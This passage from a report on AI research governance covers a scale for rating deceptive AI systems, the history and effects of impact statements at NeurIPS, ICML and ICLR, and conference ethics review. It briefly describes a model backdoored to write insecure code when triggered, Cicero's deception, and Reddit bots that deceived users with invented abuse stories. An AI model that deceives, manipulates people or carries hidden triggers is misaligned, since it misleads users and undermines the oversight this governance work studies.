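| 1 | An AI that bluffs in a card game | Ethics approval, consent where applicable, disclosure of the deception |
| 2 | Cicero, Meta's player of the negotiation game Diplomacy | Restricted code, less technical detail in papers, discussion of dual use |
| 3 | A model trained to write insecure code when it sees a certain trigger | Methods for detecting and countering the deception, monitoring, outside review before publication |
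| 4 | A system that hides corporate benefits in amendments to real bills before the US Congress | Vetted staff, notice to regulators, security audits, redacted papers |

The Zurich experiment fits Starace and colleagues' definition of deception, though they did not classify it. The bots got people to accept false statements, such as that the writer had survived a rape, and did not act as though those statements were true.

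The experiment could reasonably score 3 for ethical principles because it compromised people's autonomy and privacy and hid who was responsible for the comments. It would also score 3 for scale, since misuse could affect a whole online community, and for vulnerability, since survivors of abuse might read the invented stories. Severity and reversibility are harder to judge, but a 2 for each seems fair. The highest of these scores is 3, so the experiment belongs at level 3. The university and its critics disagreed about the severity of the harm, but the experiment would stay at level 3 even if the university was right that the risks were minimal.

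Under these rules, the researchers would have had to develop a way to detect such bots and get an outside review before sharing their draft. Level 2 also calls for periodic review if a project grows beyond its original scope, which might have caught the change to personal tailoring. The scale would have done less about the lack of consent, because it requires consent only "where applicable" and the Zurich committee had already approved a study without it. Following the scale is also voluntary.

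The proposal excludes persuasion, which Starace and colleagues distinguish from deception by whether the system operates as though its claim is true. It therefore probably doesn't cover the reward model from the 2025 experiments, the result here that would help a propagandist most. The reward model was meant to change political opinions, and an opinion about policy usually isn't simply false. The models also made false factual claims, but the definition of deception excludes errors.

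Starace and colleagues recommend that conferences ask authors to use their scale to classify their own deceptive systems in an impact or ethics statement. So far only Starace and colleagues have applied the scale, and their rating of their own work shows why an outside check would help. They built a game character that profiles players and misleads them, mostly with true statements. They rated it level 2 because the program is closely tied to one game and would need substantial rebuilding to work elsewhere. But they also write that "the methodology transfers directly to any persuasion context", and level 3 covers deceptive mechanisms that are directly transferable and scalable. A stricter evaluator could have chosen level 3, which would also have required them to develop a way to detect the deception.

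## Impact statements: what authors were asked to write and what they wrote

Starace and colleagues want authors to publish their ratings in an impact statement, the part of a paper that discusses the work's possible good and bad effects on society. NeurIPS has asked authors to consider such effects since 2020, and researchers have collected and analysed more than two thousand of the resulting statements. They know much more about what authors write than about whether writing it has any other effect.

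### A small change to peer review

In *It's Time to Do Something*, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) complained that computer scientists advertised the benefits of their work and ignored the harms, as if doctors wrote about a treatment without mentioning its side effects. They wanted reviewers to insist that every paper and grant proposal consider both harms and benefits. The twelve researchers had first published the article as a blog post in March 2018.

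Under the rule Hecht and colleagues proposed, a paper on generative models would have to discuss the damage such models could do to privacy and democratic debate. Authors would have to support their claims with earlier research or reputable journalism. Hecht and colleagues suggested that authors deciding which harms to discuss start with any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage.

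They expected the rule to change research as well as the text of papers. Researchers who had to write about harms would have a reason to alter their technology, and the field would give more credit to work that reduced harm. In one example, a researcher invents a new way to hire people online for small tasks. Ideally, she would design the system so that it didn't encourage very low pay. If she couldn't, she would say what laws or other technologies the system needed.

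Hecht and colleagues would publish a paper even if its authors and reviewers thought it would do more harm than good. But they wanted researchers who kept choosing such projects to have trouble getting jobs or promotions, as plagiarists would. A conference can't easily arrange this, because it doesn't employ the researchers. Hecht and colleagues also predicted that some authors would copy stock phrases from paper to paper, but thought even this would be better than saying nothing about a paper's impact.

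### From a required section to a checklist

NeurIPS adopted a version of the proposal in 2020. Every submission had to include a section on the work's possible consequences for society, good and bad. The section didn't count towards the page limit. Researchers whose work was very theoretical, or general with no particular application in view, could write that the section was not applicable. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that NeurIPS said it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but asked reviewers to check whether the statement was adequate.

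The requirement lasted one year. The 2021 program chairs consulted a survey of authors, among other evidence, and concluded that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) describes how the chairs replaced the section with a checklist. One question asked whether the authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. Authors could put this discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page for this and other new material, but authors could use the page for another experiment instead.

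By 2023 NeurIPS had softened the question. *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (Jessica Hullman, 2024) quotes the new version, which began "If appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper". Authors could answer yes, no or not applicable. For 2025, NeurIPS told authors they did not need a separate section but should still consider any potential harm. It still uses a checklist in 2026, with questions that draw on its code of ethics.

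ICML, by contrast, required a separate section for impact statements by 2024. It also supplied a standard statement for authors with little to add. In it, authors state that their goal is to advance machine learning and that their work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Under ICML's 2026 rules, authors may still use this statement word for word if the consequences are well established. ICML encourages them to think first, because the statement will be visible if a reviewer later flags the paper for ethics review. Anyone can search ICML's papers for this wording, but a match doesn't show whether the authors considered the consequences before using it.

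Under ICML's *Research Ethics* guidelines, authors must make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods or applications, but they don't have to cover every speculative use of a general-purpose method. A paper presenting a voice cloner would clearly have to discuss fraud. "LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" could probably have left out deepfakes, even though people later used the method to make image generators reproduce real people's faces.

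ICLR recommends a statement of no more than a page but doesn't require one. Its 2026 guide tells authors they can omit it if they know of no ethical issues with their paper. The rule is the same for 2027, which covered papers submitted in September 2026, so discussing how people might use a model remains optional. ICLR now also requires authors to include a statement on the AI tools they used themselves.

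| Conference | Separate section on effects on society | What authors with nothing to report can do |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Not required, but authors complete a checklist | Answer "no" or "not applicable" |
| ICML | Required | Print the ready-made statement |
| ICLR | Recommended, up to one page | Leave it out |

Conferences on language technology, where many papers on text generators appear, also use a checklist. ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing service they share, based it largely on the 2021 NeurIPS version and also expects authors to discuss good and bad effects in the paper itself. Since EMNLP 2025, these conferences have published the completed checklists of accepted papers, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), so readers can compare an author's answers with the paper.

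### What authors wrote for NeurIPS

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. About 10% of all papers effectively opted out, compared with 25% of theory papers. The average statement was 169 words long, and the shortest was two words, "Not applicable". Authors used words for "positive" 4.6 times per statement and words for "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, because an author may mention a use in healthcare as a benefit without using any such word.

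Impact statements in papers on computer vision, the field that includes face generators, averaged 166 words. Those in papers on language averaged 340 words, or 223 without OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. The GPT-3 statement was the longest of all, at 4,337 words, and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis.

OpenAI also withheld GPT-3's weights, so in this case a long discussion of harm accompanied a restricted release. But OpenAI had been restricting releases since early 2019, before NeurIPS asked for impact statements, so the requirement is unlikely to be the reason.

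Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). Bias came up in 24%, the reliability of systems in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and labour in 6%. Some authors did not mention harms, or wrote that there were none.

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. Most of these 37 had spent less than two hours on the impact statement. More than three quarters thought reviewers had not taken it into account at all, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge it. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another said the requirement "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". The survey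 was small, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer it.

When NeurIPS dropped the required section in 2021, far fewer authors wrote about effects on society. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, found such a discussion in 768 papers, or 32.9%. The year before, about 90% of papers had at least attempted one. Liu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "societal impact", so they could have missed discussions that used other words. They read a dozen of the papers their search had excluded and found no discussion in any of them. A dozen is a small sample, but even if the search had missed a fifth of the discussions, the total would still have been far below 90%.

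Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 discussions. In 33 (14%), authors mentioned malicious users, who might, for example, make deepfakes or fake news. In only 26 (11%) did authors propose a way to reduce any of the harms they described, and in five (2.2%) they had carried one out. One of these five teams worried about the environmental impact of training large models and offered a method that needed much less computation. They may have wanted such a method anyway, since it also saves time and money.

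Many authors passed responsibility to somebody else. Some told users to take care without explaining how. A paper on video said that people could use its approach "for a variety of purposes beyond our control". Others argued that their paper added no harm beyond what the rest of their subfield already caused. Shevlane and Dafoe set aside a similar argument, that another group will soon publish the same thing, because every group could make it. If each new deepfake paper adds nothing to the overall risk of deepfakes, nobody is responsible for their improvement from year to year.

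### Papers on synthetic speech and music

The NeurIPS studies cover all kinds of machine learning. *The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models* (Barnett, 2023) covers only papers about generating speech, music and other sounds, most of which had appeared outside NeurIPS. Barnett screened 884 papers dated between February 2018 and the start of February 2023 and analysed the 171 that fitted the criteria. Of these, 112 (65%) described at least one wider benefit of the work, and 16 (9%) described at least one wider harm.

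Of the 103 papers on speech, ten described a harm, and six of these mentioned fraud or phishing. Most of the 16 papers discussed harms in one to three sentences. The harms they named, such as impersonating a victim's friends or family, apply to almost any system that imitates voices. Barnett therefore thinks it far more likely that the other authors neglected the question than that they had nothing to report.

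The share of papers describing a harm did not grow after NeurIPS introduced its impact statement requirement. It was five of 35 papers in 2020, four of 41 in 2021 and four of 42 in 2022. These figures are weak evidence of the requirement's effect, because only six of the 171 papers came from NeurIPS. One of the 16 papers that described a harm was from NeurIPS, and it dates from 2020, the only year the statement was compulsory.

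In two of the 16 papers, the authors also said they were withholding something because of the potential harm. The developers of a system that turns text into music had no plans to release their models, citing the risk of misappropriating creative work. The developers of Guided-TTS 2, which can imitate a speaker from a ten-second recording, withheld their code but expected people to misuse the technology anyway. The papers don't show whether writing about harm led to these decisions or explained decisions already made.

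Barnett's search ended within weeks of Microsoft's announcement of VALL-E, and the share of speech papers that mention misuse may well have risen since. But later VALL-E papers carry near-identical warnings, which suggests that a higher share would not necessarily mean researchers were thinking harder about each system.

### Why authors play safe

The reviewers who read an impact statement also help decide whether to accept the paper. Suppose a team has built a voice cloner and realises that scammers could use it to get past a bank's telephone checks. A reviewer may flag the paper or like it less if the team describes this risk in detail, but may also object if the team writes nothing. The safest choice is to mention fraud in a sentence or two and call for better detectors.

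Ashurst and colleagues suggest that researchers may concentrate on risks that are minor or that don't threaten their own or their organisation's interests. At NeurIPS in 2020, about 39% of papers had at least one author from industry, and 13% had one from Google.

Fear of reviewers can't be the whole explanation, because most authors in Abuhamad and Rheault's survey thought that reviewers ignored the statements. Someone who believes this has little to fear from being candid, but also little reason to put much work into the statement. Telling reviewers not to punish candour might help nervous authors, but it wouldn't give indifferent ones a reason to do more.

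NeurIPS has tried to reassure authors who are nervous about disclosing potential harm. Its 2026 guidelines for reviewers of papers on evaluations and datasets state that answering "no" to a checklist question is typically not grounds for rejection, and that authors "should be rewarded rather than punished" for being open about potential harm. Reviewers may find this hard to apply, because a frank account of how to misuse a model also gives them more reasons to worry about it.

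Even a willing author may not know what to write. Hullman doubts that people trained to solve technical problems will be good at anticipating social ones. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British research funder that asked nanoscience applicants to list the possible environmental, health and social risks of their projects. Very few applicants mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most listed minor risks, such as laboratory safety. In interviews, applicants said the task had felt beyond their expertise. Those who thought more broadly had brought specialists from other fields into their projects.

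The nanoscience applicants were at least writing before they started work. Authors usually finish a project before they submit a paper to a conference, so a team that first considers misuse while writing its impact statement has already trained the model. It can still change the paper or how it releases the model, but it can't choose a different project. Barnett describes a pilot scheme that required researchers to consider the effects on society before they could receive funding. All participants saw some benefit and were willing to take part again. This shows that researchers will tolerate an earlier requirement, but not that it changes their projects.

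### The case that reflection works slowly

Supporters of impact statements can reply that any effect is more likely to appear in researchers' later projects than in the current one. Prunkl and colleagues suggest that, over time, the requirement could produce researchers who are used to thinking about consequences and choose their projects accordingly. Even if nobody learns anything from a doctoral student's two dull sentences about voice fraud, writing them might lead the student to work on detecting cloned voices the next year.

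Prunkl and colleagues also think the statements can help people other than the authors. A policymaker who reads about a new kind of impersonation in a research paper has more time to prepare than one who hears about it from victims. But the statements have to be specific and honest, because a policymaker learns nothing new from reading that people could misuse speech technology for fraud.

Reflection plausibly changes later projects, and Leahy's decision not to release his version of GPT-2 shows that a researcher can change his mind after thinking about the norms of his field. However, he changed his mind after talking to someone who disagreed with him, not after writing a section of a paper. Authors who spend less than two hours on a statement and discuss it only with their co-authors, as most in the survey did, are less likely to hear serious objections to their plans.

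None of these studies could detect a slow effect, because none followed authors to their next project. They mostly measured what authors wrote, the first of the four outcomes a norm might change. Liu and colleagues' five cases provide some evidence about what authors built, and Barnett's two cases provide some about what they released, but neither study can show that a paper's discussion of harm caused the difference. The studies contain no information about what misusers did.

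A commenter on Hullman's article proposed that NeurIPS exempt a random half of its papers from the impact statement requirement, then check a year later whether those papers had led to more harm than the rest. It would be easier to compare what the two groups released than to compare harm. The experiment would test for an immediate effect. To find a slower one, NeurIPS would have to assign researchers instead of papers, follow their projects for several years, and deal with the many papers whose authors came from both groups.

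### Citing the critics

Hullman accepts that the statements will probably remain and proposes a way to make them less of a chore. Authors would discuss the effects of their work in the section on related research, and would have to cite what critics and social scientists had already written. They would add their own thoughts only where they saw a gap. In a voice-cloning paper, for example, they might cite an experiment on how often listeners mistake a clone for a real person, instead of guessing.

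Researchers already know how to do this. They also know that reviewers will complain if they leave out a relevant paper, but they have little idea how reviewers judge an impact statement. The critics they cite have less reason than the researchers do to play down the harm. Finally, some authors write the related research section early, while they can still change the project, though Hullman doubts that this would often make much difference.

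Priyanka Nanayakkara, who led the study of 300 statements, pointed out to Hullman that the existing requirement assumes authors are uniquely placed to comment on a technology's harms before anyone uses it. Hullman agrees that authors know the details better than most critics, but thinks this matters less than their poor incentives and lack of training.

The commenter who proposed the experiment thought the suggestion would make things worse. Hurried authors would copy the same few citations from one another, whether or not the cited papers were good. Critics would compete to write the standard critique of each technique, and people would keep citing it after better work had appeared. The commenter said some papers already received citations of this kind. Reviewers could catch an irrelevant citation more easily than an insincere sentence, but they would need to know the critical literature.

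Hullman's proposal would probably work best for familiar harms, such as phone scams with cloned voices, where authors can find evidence and have no excuse for being vague. It would help less with a new capability. When Microsoft's researchers first cloned a voice from three seconds of speech, they could have cited earlier work on voice fraud, but they could explain better than any critic what a scammer could do with so short a recording.

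## How ethics review of flagged papers works

In ethics review, someone other than the authors considers the harm a paper might do. NeurIPS introduced it in 2020, together with impact statements, after people on Twitter criticised several papers from the previous year's conference. One of these described a generative model that generated a matching face from a voice recording, which a well-known AI ethics researcher called transphobic. An organiser of the 2020 conference told Shevlane that the previous committee had passed this on as a problem that really needed attention.

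### From flag to decision

At NeurIPS, a technical reviewer who worries that a voice-cloning paper could enable fraud can flag it for ethics review and choose an area of concern, such as privacy or harmful applications. The area chair can also flag it. In 2021, an algorithm then sent each flagged paper to two ethics reviewers with suitable expertise, according to the organisers' account, *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021).

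NeurIPS (2026) asked ethics reviewers for its 2026 conference to review up to five papers each, mostly between 6 and 20 July, with an emergency period until 13 August. A voice cloner released on the day of the submission deadline would have been online for two months before ethics review began.

The ethics reviewers compare the paper with the conference's code of ethics, describe any risks and recommend changes. The authors and technical reviewers can read these anonymous comments during the author response period. In 2021, ethics reviewers often asked only for more discussion of the problem, but sometimes they asked for further experiments, a different dataset or limits on who could get the data and code.

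Ethics reviewers can only advise. At NeurIPS in 2021, the program chairs and ethics review chairs decided the most serious cases. The *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) left any rejection on ethical grounds to the area chairs. The conference's 2026 rules still allow rejection only in rare situations, for gross violations of the code. When NeurIPS has rejected papers for this reason, it has given the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

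NeurIPS doesn't publicly label flagged papers, and if a paper is accepted, its authors can choose whether to publish its ethics reviews. This protects authors from public criticism over a mistaken flag, but it also means outsiders mostly see the cases authors are willing to show.

A conference can also accept a paper conditionally, publishing it only if the final version contains certain changes. One such paper at NeurIPS in 2021 presented a method for identifying people by how they play chess, and implied that similar methods could identify people in other ways. The program chairs asked the authors to address the risks, and the authors added a section arguing that researchers should study identification in a harmless setting like chess before somebody develops it for a riskier one. This section was enough to get the paper accepted, but Shevlane considers its argument a justification invented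 afterwards, because the introduction had presented chess as a test for more general tools.

NAACL, a conference on language technology, used a similar process in 2021. Technical reviewers flagged 143 of 1,797 main-track submissions for ethics review, along with 13 from two smaller tracks. The two ethics chairs removed those that reviewers seemed to have flagged by mistake, mostly ones with no written reason, which left 113. Each went to two ethics reviewers from countries other than the authors' own, to reduce the chance of repercussions for the reviewers. They considered both the research and how the authors described it.

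Of the 30 papers that still had a good chance of acceptance, the ethics chairs then recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 with conditions, and rejecting four. The program chairs, who made the final decisions, report in NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* that they accepted seven papers conditionally, later confirming six and rejecting one. Most of the conditions concerned research on human participants or the rules of websites that authors had taken data from, rather than how people might use a text generator.

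Conferences in this field have since made it harder to flag papers carelessly. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* require anyone who flags a paper to explain why, and the ethics chairs make an initial assessment before sending the paper for a full ethics review.

### How many papers reviewers flag

In the first year of its ethics review, NeurIPS had 22 ethics reviewers and gave them only the 13 papers that had both a flag and strong technical reviews. It rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven conditionally, according to a statement quoted in *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity. Some authors had to rewrite their impact statements thoroughly, and others had to make changes such as removing a problematic dataset. The blogger couldn't tell what criteria NeurIPS had used for the four rejections, and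 warned that there was a fine line between enforcing ethics and rejecting papers because people dislike their results.

In 2021 NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers and decided to review every flagged paper, including those likely to fail on technical grounds. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. NeurIPS accepted eight conditionally, all of which met their conditions, and rejected one on ethical grounds. Bengio and colleagues explain that there was not realistically enough time to make the necessary changes to the rejected paper before the final version was due.

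NeurIPS rejected four of 13 flagged papers on ethical grounds in 2020 and one of 265 in 2021. These figures overstate how much more lenient it became, because most of the 265 would have been rejected anyway. NeurIPS accepted about 16% of them, or roughly 42. Adding the one it rejected on ethical grounds gives about 43 papers comparable to the 13 from 2020. NeurIPS rejected or attached conditions to nine of these 43, compared with 11 of the 13. So the organisers intervened less often in 2021, perhaps because reviewers were flagging less serious problems.

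The table shows flags in each conference's main track. It leaves out NeurIPS's separate track for papers that present datasets and tests.

| Conference | Submissions | Flagged for ethics review | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
| NAACL 2021 | 1,797 | 143 | 8.0% |
| NeurIPS 2022, as counted in 2022 | 10,411 | 419 | 4.0% |
| NeurIPS 2022, as counted in 2023 | 10,411 | 362 | 3.5% |
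| NeurIPS 2023 | 12,345 | 395 | 3.2% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 1,100 | 5.6% |

NeurIPS organisers have published two different counts of flagged papers for 2022. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) gives 419 in the main track and 81 in the dataset track, a total of 500. NeurIPS (2023) gives 362 and 112, a total of 474. Neither post explains the difference.

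By either count, the share of main-track papers with a flag fell in 2023. The organisers saw a similar fall across both tracks as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but the main-track fall could come entirely from reviewers using the form better. Luccioni and colleagues had found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of their 419 papers. Without those, the share for 2022 would be 3.0%, slightly lower than in 2023. Reviewers in 2023 also had to name an area of concern, which may have discouraged careless flags.

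The new form also makes it harder to tell whether reviewers became more worried about misuse. Flags for "inappropriate potential applications and impact", the category that best fits a voice cloner or a propaganda generator, rose from 47 in 2022 to 76 in 2023. But in 2022 reviewers flagged 80 papers without naming an area and marked another 38 "I don't know". Some of the rise may have come from reviewers naming concerns they would have left unspecified the year before.

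Luccioni and colleagues counted 81 dataset papers, confirmed ethical issues in 31, and considered 25 of these serious. Another four were severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. The track's chairs made the final decision.

ICLR publishes the reviews of all its submissions, so outsiders can count the flags. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* found 107 flagged submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. Part of the increase reflects the conference's growth. ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions that year. When ICLR's organisers screened 190 flagged papers in 2023, they first had to decide whether the ethics committee or the program chairs should lead. ICLR explains that ethical questions often overlap with policy, law and technical expertise.

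It is hard to find enough ethics reviewers when a conference flags many papers. If each of 1,100 flagged papers needs two ethics reviews and each ethics reviewer takes five papers, the conference needs 440 ethics reviewers. NeurIPS had 396 in 2023, for fewer than half as many flagged papers.

### Whether reviewers find the right papers

Bengio and colleagues named generators of realistic fake content among the most common ethical issues at NeurIPS in 2021. Their examples were text generators, image generators that can make faces, and voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's. They said authors hadn't reflected enough on this kind of research, so they were criticising the discussion in the papers more than the decision to build the models.

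Technical reviewers still failed to flag some of these papers. Late in the 2021 review process, the program chairs ran a keyword search and found unflagged papers on generating faces and voices. They also found papers that used datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. The 2022 organisers searched again for terms such as "surveillance", "facial recognition" and "biometric data generation". Bengio and colleagues recommended that later conferences search early and automatically instead of relying on reviewers.

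A search can only find papers that use the expected words. Shevlane makes this point about surveillance, which much AI research can contribute to without mentioning. The problem is smaller for voice cloning, because a paper on it will almost certainly mention speech or speakers. But a search broad enough to find every such paper would also return many harmless papers on transcription and translation.

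A 2021 NeurIPS experiment showed how much flags depend on who reviews a paper. Two independent committees reviewed the same 882 submissions. One flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

One committee flagged 23 of the 882 papers and the other flagged 22, with three papers in common. That is about five times the overlap expected if they had flagged papers at random (23 × 22 ÷ 882, or about 0.6), so the flags probably weren't arbitrary, though three papers are too few for a precise comparison. But when one committee flagged a paper, the other also flagged it only about 13% of the time, so a voice-cloning paper could easily get an ethics review from one committee and none from the other.

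Reviewers within a committee also rarely agreed on which papers to flag. Of all 9,122 submissions, only eight had flags from more than one reviewer. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* describes the same pattern in 25 sampled ICLR cases, where usually only one of three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern and the others discussed technical issues.

The ethics reviewers also disagreed with one another. Their form had a box to tick if a paper had no ethical issue. Based on the percentages that Bengio and colleagues report, both reviewers ticked it for about 35% of the papers with two ethics reviews, only one did for about 26%, and neither did for the remaining 39%. Reviewers disagreed in about 35% of cases about whether the authors had adequately acknowledged the issue.

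Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because two careful people can weigh a voice cloner's benefits and dangers differently. But some reviewers mistakenly flagged papers for poorly presented results. Others flagged plagiarism, which they should have reported to the program chairs but which the form wrongly listed as an ethical issue. In 2022, reviewers flagged more than 112 main-track papers without explanation, so ethics reviewers sometimes had to guess what the problem was.

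### Why NeurIPS accepted fewer flagged papers

In 2021 NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers and 25.6% of all submissions. The gap was wider among papers that were reviewed, because the overall figure includes papers that never reached a reviewer and so could not have been flagged. Authors also withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20% of all submissions. These figures do not establish that a flag makes a paper less likely to be accepted.

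However, NeurIPS rejected only one main-track paper on ethical grounds. At the overall acceptance rate, it would have accepted about 68 of the 265 flagged papers, 26 more than it did, so official ethical rejections explain almost none of the gap. The mistaken flags suggest another explanation, which is that reviewers may flag papers partly because they are badly written or badly tested. Such papers would do worse even if nobody read the ethics reviews.

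A flag might still hurt a paper's chances unofficially. A technical reviewer who reads a critical ethics review may lower a score, and authors who expect trouble may withdraw. NeurIPS could look for such effects in the 39 papers that two committees reviewed but only one flagged, by comparing each paper's scores with and without the flag. Lower scores with a flag would not prove that the flag caused them, because a reviewer who dislikes a paper may be more likely both to flag it and to give it a low score.

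### A reworded paper and a prize-winning one

In 2021 NeurIPS published *Neural Rule-Execution Tracking Machine For Transformer-Based Text Generation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues), which describes a method for controlling text generators. A user can require, for example, that the first sentence of a story contain the word "apple" and be 15 words long. In a test that required putting two given phrases in particular sentences of a set length, the method succeeded 78.8% of the time, compared with 15% for an ordinary model. Finer control is useful for translation and could also help people produce propaganda.

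Shevlane read the ethics reviews and found that they focused on the tone of the paper's discussion. One reviewer urged the authors to avoid "general optimistic speculations" about the benefits. The authors had suggested that AI could help fight misleading content. An ethics reviewer objected that they had not acknowledged how hard that is, and called this "a key ethical weakness".

The reviewer recommended that the authors use wording from the review, and they did. The published paper says that reducing the risks could be an "extremely complex socio-technical problem", and that anyone using the method in the real world should first analyse its benefits and harms carefully. It also links to the source code.

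The ethics review addressed the paper's discussion of misuse. This gave readers a more accurate account of the risks, which has some value, but it didn't change the tool available to someone who wanted to misuse it. Rejecting the paper would probably have prevented little misuse, because the method was a modest addition to text generators that people could already download.

GPT-3 was a much larger advance, and both OpenAI and its critics worried about bias and misuse. NeurIPS gave the GPT-3 paper a Best Paper award in the first year of ethics review. Shevlane takes this as evidence that ethics review isn't meant to block such work, even when many people think it poses risks to society.

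Rejecting the GPT-3 paper would have achieved little, because the preprint was already public and OpenAI controlled access to the model. But awards show younger researchers what kind of work the field admires, so NeurIPS could have used its prizes to reward caution.

### Four limits of review by conferences

Shevlane argues that peer review is a poor foundation for controlling dangerous AI, and gives four reasons.

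Reviewers judge one paper at a time, but most harm comes from many advances that people combine over years. Nearly all modern AI systems learn with an algorithm that became known through a 1986 paper, and no reviewer in 1986 could have predicted deepfakes from it. Fewer than 20% of the papers at NeurIPS 2019 were about applications. One paper submitted to ICLR 2022 included a warning that very general AI might one day escape human control. A reviewer asked the authors to discuss the implications of their specific paper instead, and they replaced the warning with a statement that they could foresee no negative social impact.

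This objection applies fully to general methods like LoRA, but it is weaker for a paper on a finished voice cloner, because the cloner's likely misuse is obvious from the paper alone.

The second reason is that authors avoid saying anything that might annoy a reviewer. An academic told Shevlane that people therefore stick to "really uncontroversial things like climate change and unemployment". Several others suspected that companies' lawyers and press officers also check their researchers' impact statements, because a journalist could turn a frank one into an embarrassing headline.

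The choice between accepting and rejecting a paper is also too blunt. Reviewers could reject every paper they expected to do more harm than good, but researchers do not agree on how to estimate this. A strict standard might also exclude a large share of the conference's papers, including much of the best work, since the papers that advance AI most are often the ones that add most to its dangers. In 2021, NeurIPS rejected nearly 7,000 papers for academic reasons and one for ethical reasons. Shevlane concludes that because organisers can hardly ever reject a paper on ethical grounds, ethics reviewers tend to focus on problems that authors can fix by rewriting a paragraph.

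Physicists tried something more ambitious in 1939, when Leo Szilard, who feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb, helped arrange for the journal *Physical Review* to register new papers on nuclear fission without publishing them. Authors could later prove that they had been first, so they gave up less by staying silent. The plan failed because a French team published the key result in *Nature*. If an AI conference tried this, rival conferences could still publish the same findings, and the conference could not keep a paper secret if its authors had already posted a preprint.

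Researchers do not know who uses their work, and neither they nor ethics reviewers have the control over users that a laboratory gets from hosting a model itself. Reviewers sometimes ask for a warning. For example, they required a paper on reconstructing medical scans to include a warning that nobody should use its method on patients without further study. But a company can ignore such a warning or never read it.

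These limits help explain why ethics reviewers often discuss how researchers treated people and data. In 2021 they examined a paper on using a headband that records brain activity to estimate how hard people are thinking. They asked about data protection, although the participants had consented and the data was anonymous. They did not focus on what might happen if employers or governments used such headbands.

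NAACL's program chairs also thought a conference was the wrong place for much of this work, though for more practical reasons. They found it very difficult to judge a study once it was finished, and felt they lacked the expertise to decide questions of copyright and website rules. They wanted to leave legal questions to the authors' employers and research on people to institutional review boards, the university committees that approve such studies. A review board can spend months discussing a plan with researchers who can still change it.

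Approval by a review board would suit an experiment on persuasion better than a voice cloner, because boards mainly protect the people who take part in a study, and a team that trains a model on existing recordings may not recruit anyone. NAACL's program chairs admit that the boards would need to learn more about AI's effects on society. Some researchers have no review board, and Luccioni and colleagues did not require one because access to boards varies so much between countries. Approval is not always enough either, since the University of Zurich's committee had approved the secret experiment on Reddit.

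### Review as education

The NeurIPS organisers, Bengio and colleagues, call ethics reviews "educational, not prohibitive" and say they want to prompt reflection rather than police submissions, so they reviewed even papers with little chance of acceptance. They do not claim to keep dangerous models out of circulation. NAACL's ethics chairs also described their goals as primarily educational and thought a punitive process would be counterproductive.

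By this standard, one rejection among 9,122 submissions isn't a failure. A doctoral student whose voice-cloning paper is rejected on technical grounds may still learn from an ethics reviewer how scammers use such tools, and may restrict access to the next model. Some authors made significant improvements to their papers and told the 2021 organisers that the ethics reviews had helped them. Luccioni and colleagues also report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford started their own ethics reviews and cited NeurIPS as an inspiration. A review inside a laboratory could do more, because it can happen before anyone trains or releases a model.

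There is less evidence that many authors learned much from ethics review. They replied to only 140 of the 452 ethics reviews in 2021 (31%), though some may have changed their papers without replying. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* found that most authors who resubmitted flagged papers after ICLR left the methods and procedures in question unchanged. The disagreement between committees also suggests that many authors who might have benefited from an ethics review never received one.

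Computer security conferences are stricter. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026) reports interviews with people who have organised or published at these conferences. One former program chair said that if a conference never rejects anyone for unethical behaviour, people who might want to act unethically have no incentive not to. Another thought that rejection was itself a learning experience. A junior researcher disagreed and argued that publishing such work would let more people help develop a solution. But most interviewees thought that even very important results should be rejected if the researchers had obtained them unethically.

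That rule would clearly cover a team that experimented on people without their consent, but not one that trained a voice cloner on recordings from willing speakers, because the danger there is in how other people might use the model. To reject the voice-cloning paper, a conference would have to decide that ethically conducted research was too dangerous to publish, which NeurIPS has mostly avoided doing.

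## Release conditions in conference rules, and their conflict with open science

Ethics reviewers mostly ask authors to change the text of a paper, but some conference rules cover what authors release. NeurIPS, for example, tells authors to put safeguards on models that people are likely to misuse. The same conferences want other researchers to be able to check published results, which is easiest when authors share everything. A team that has built a voice cloner has to meet both demands.

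### What NeurIPS asks of a risky release

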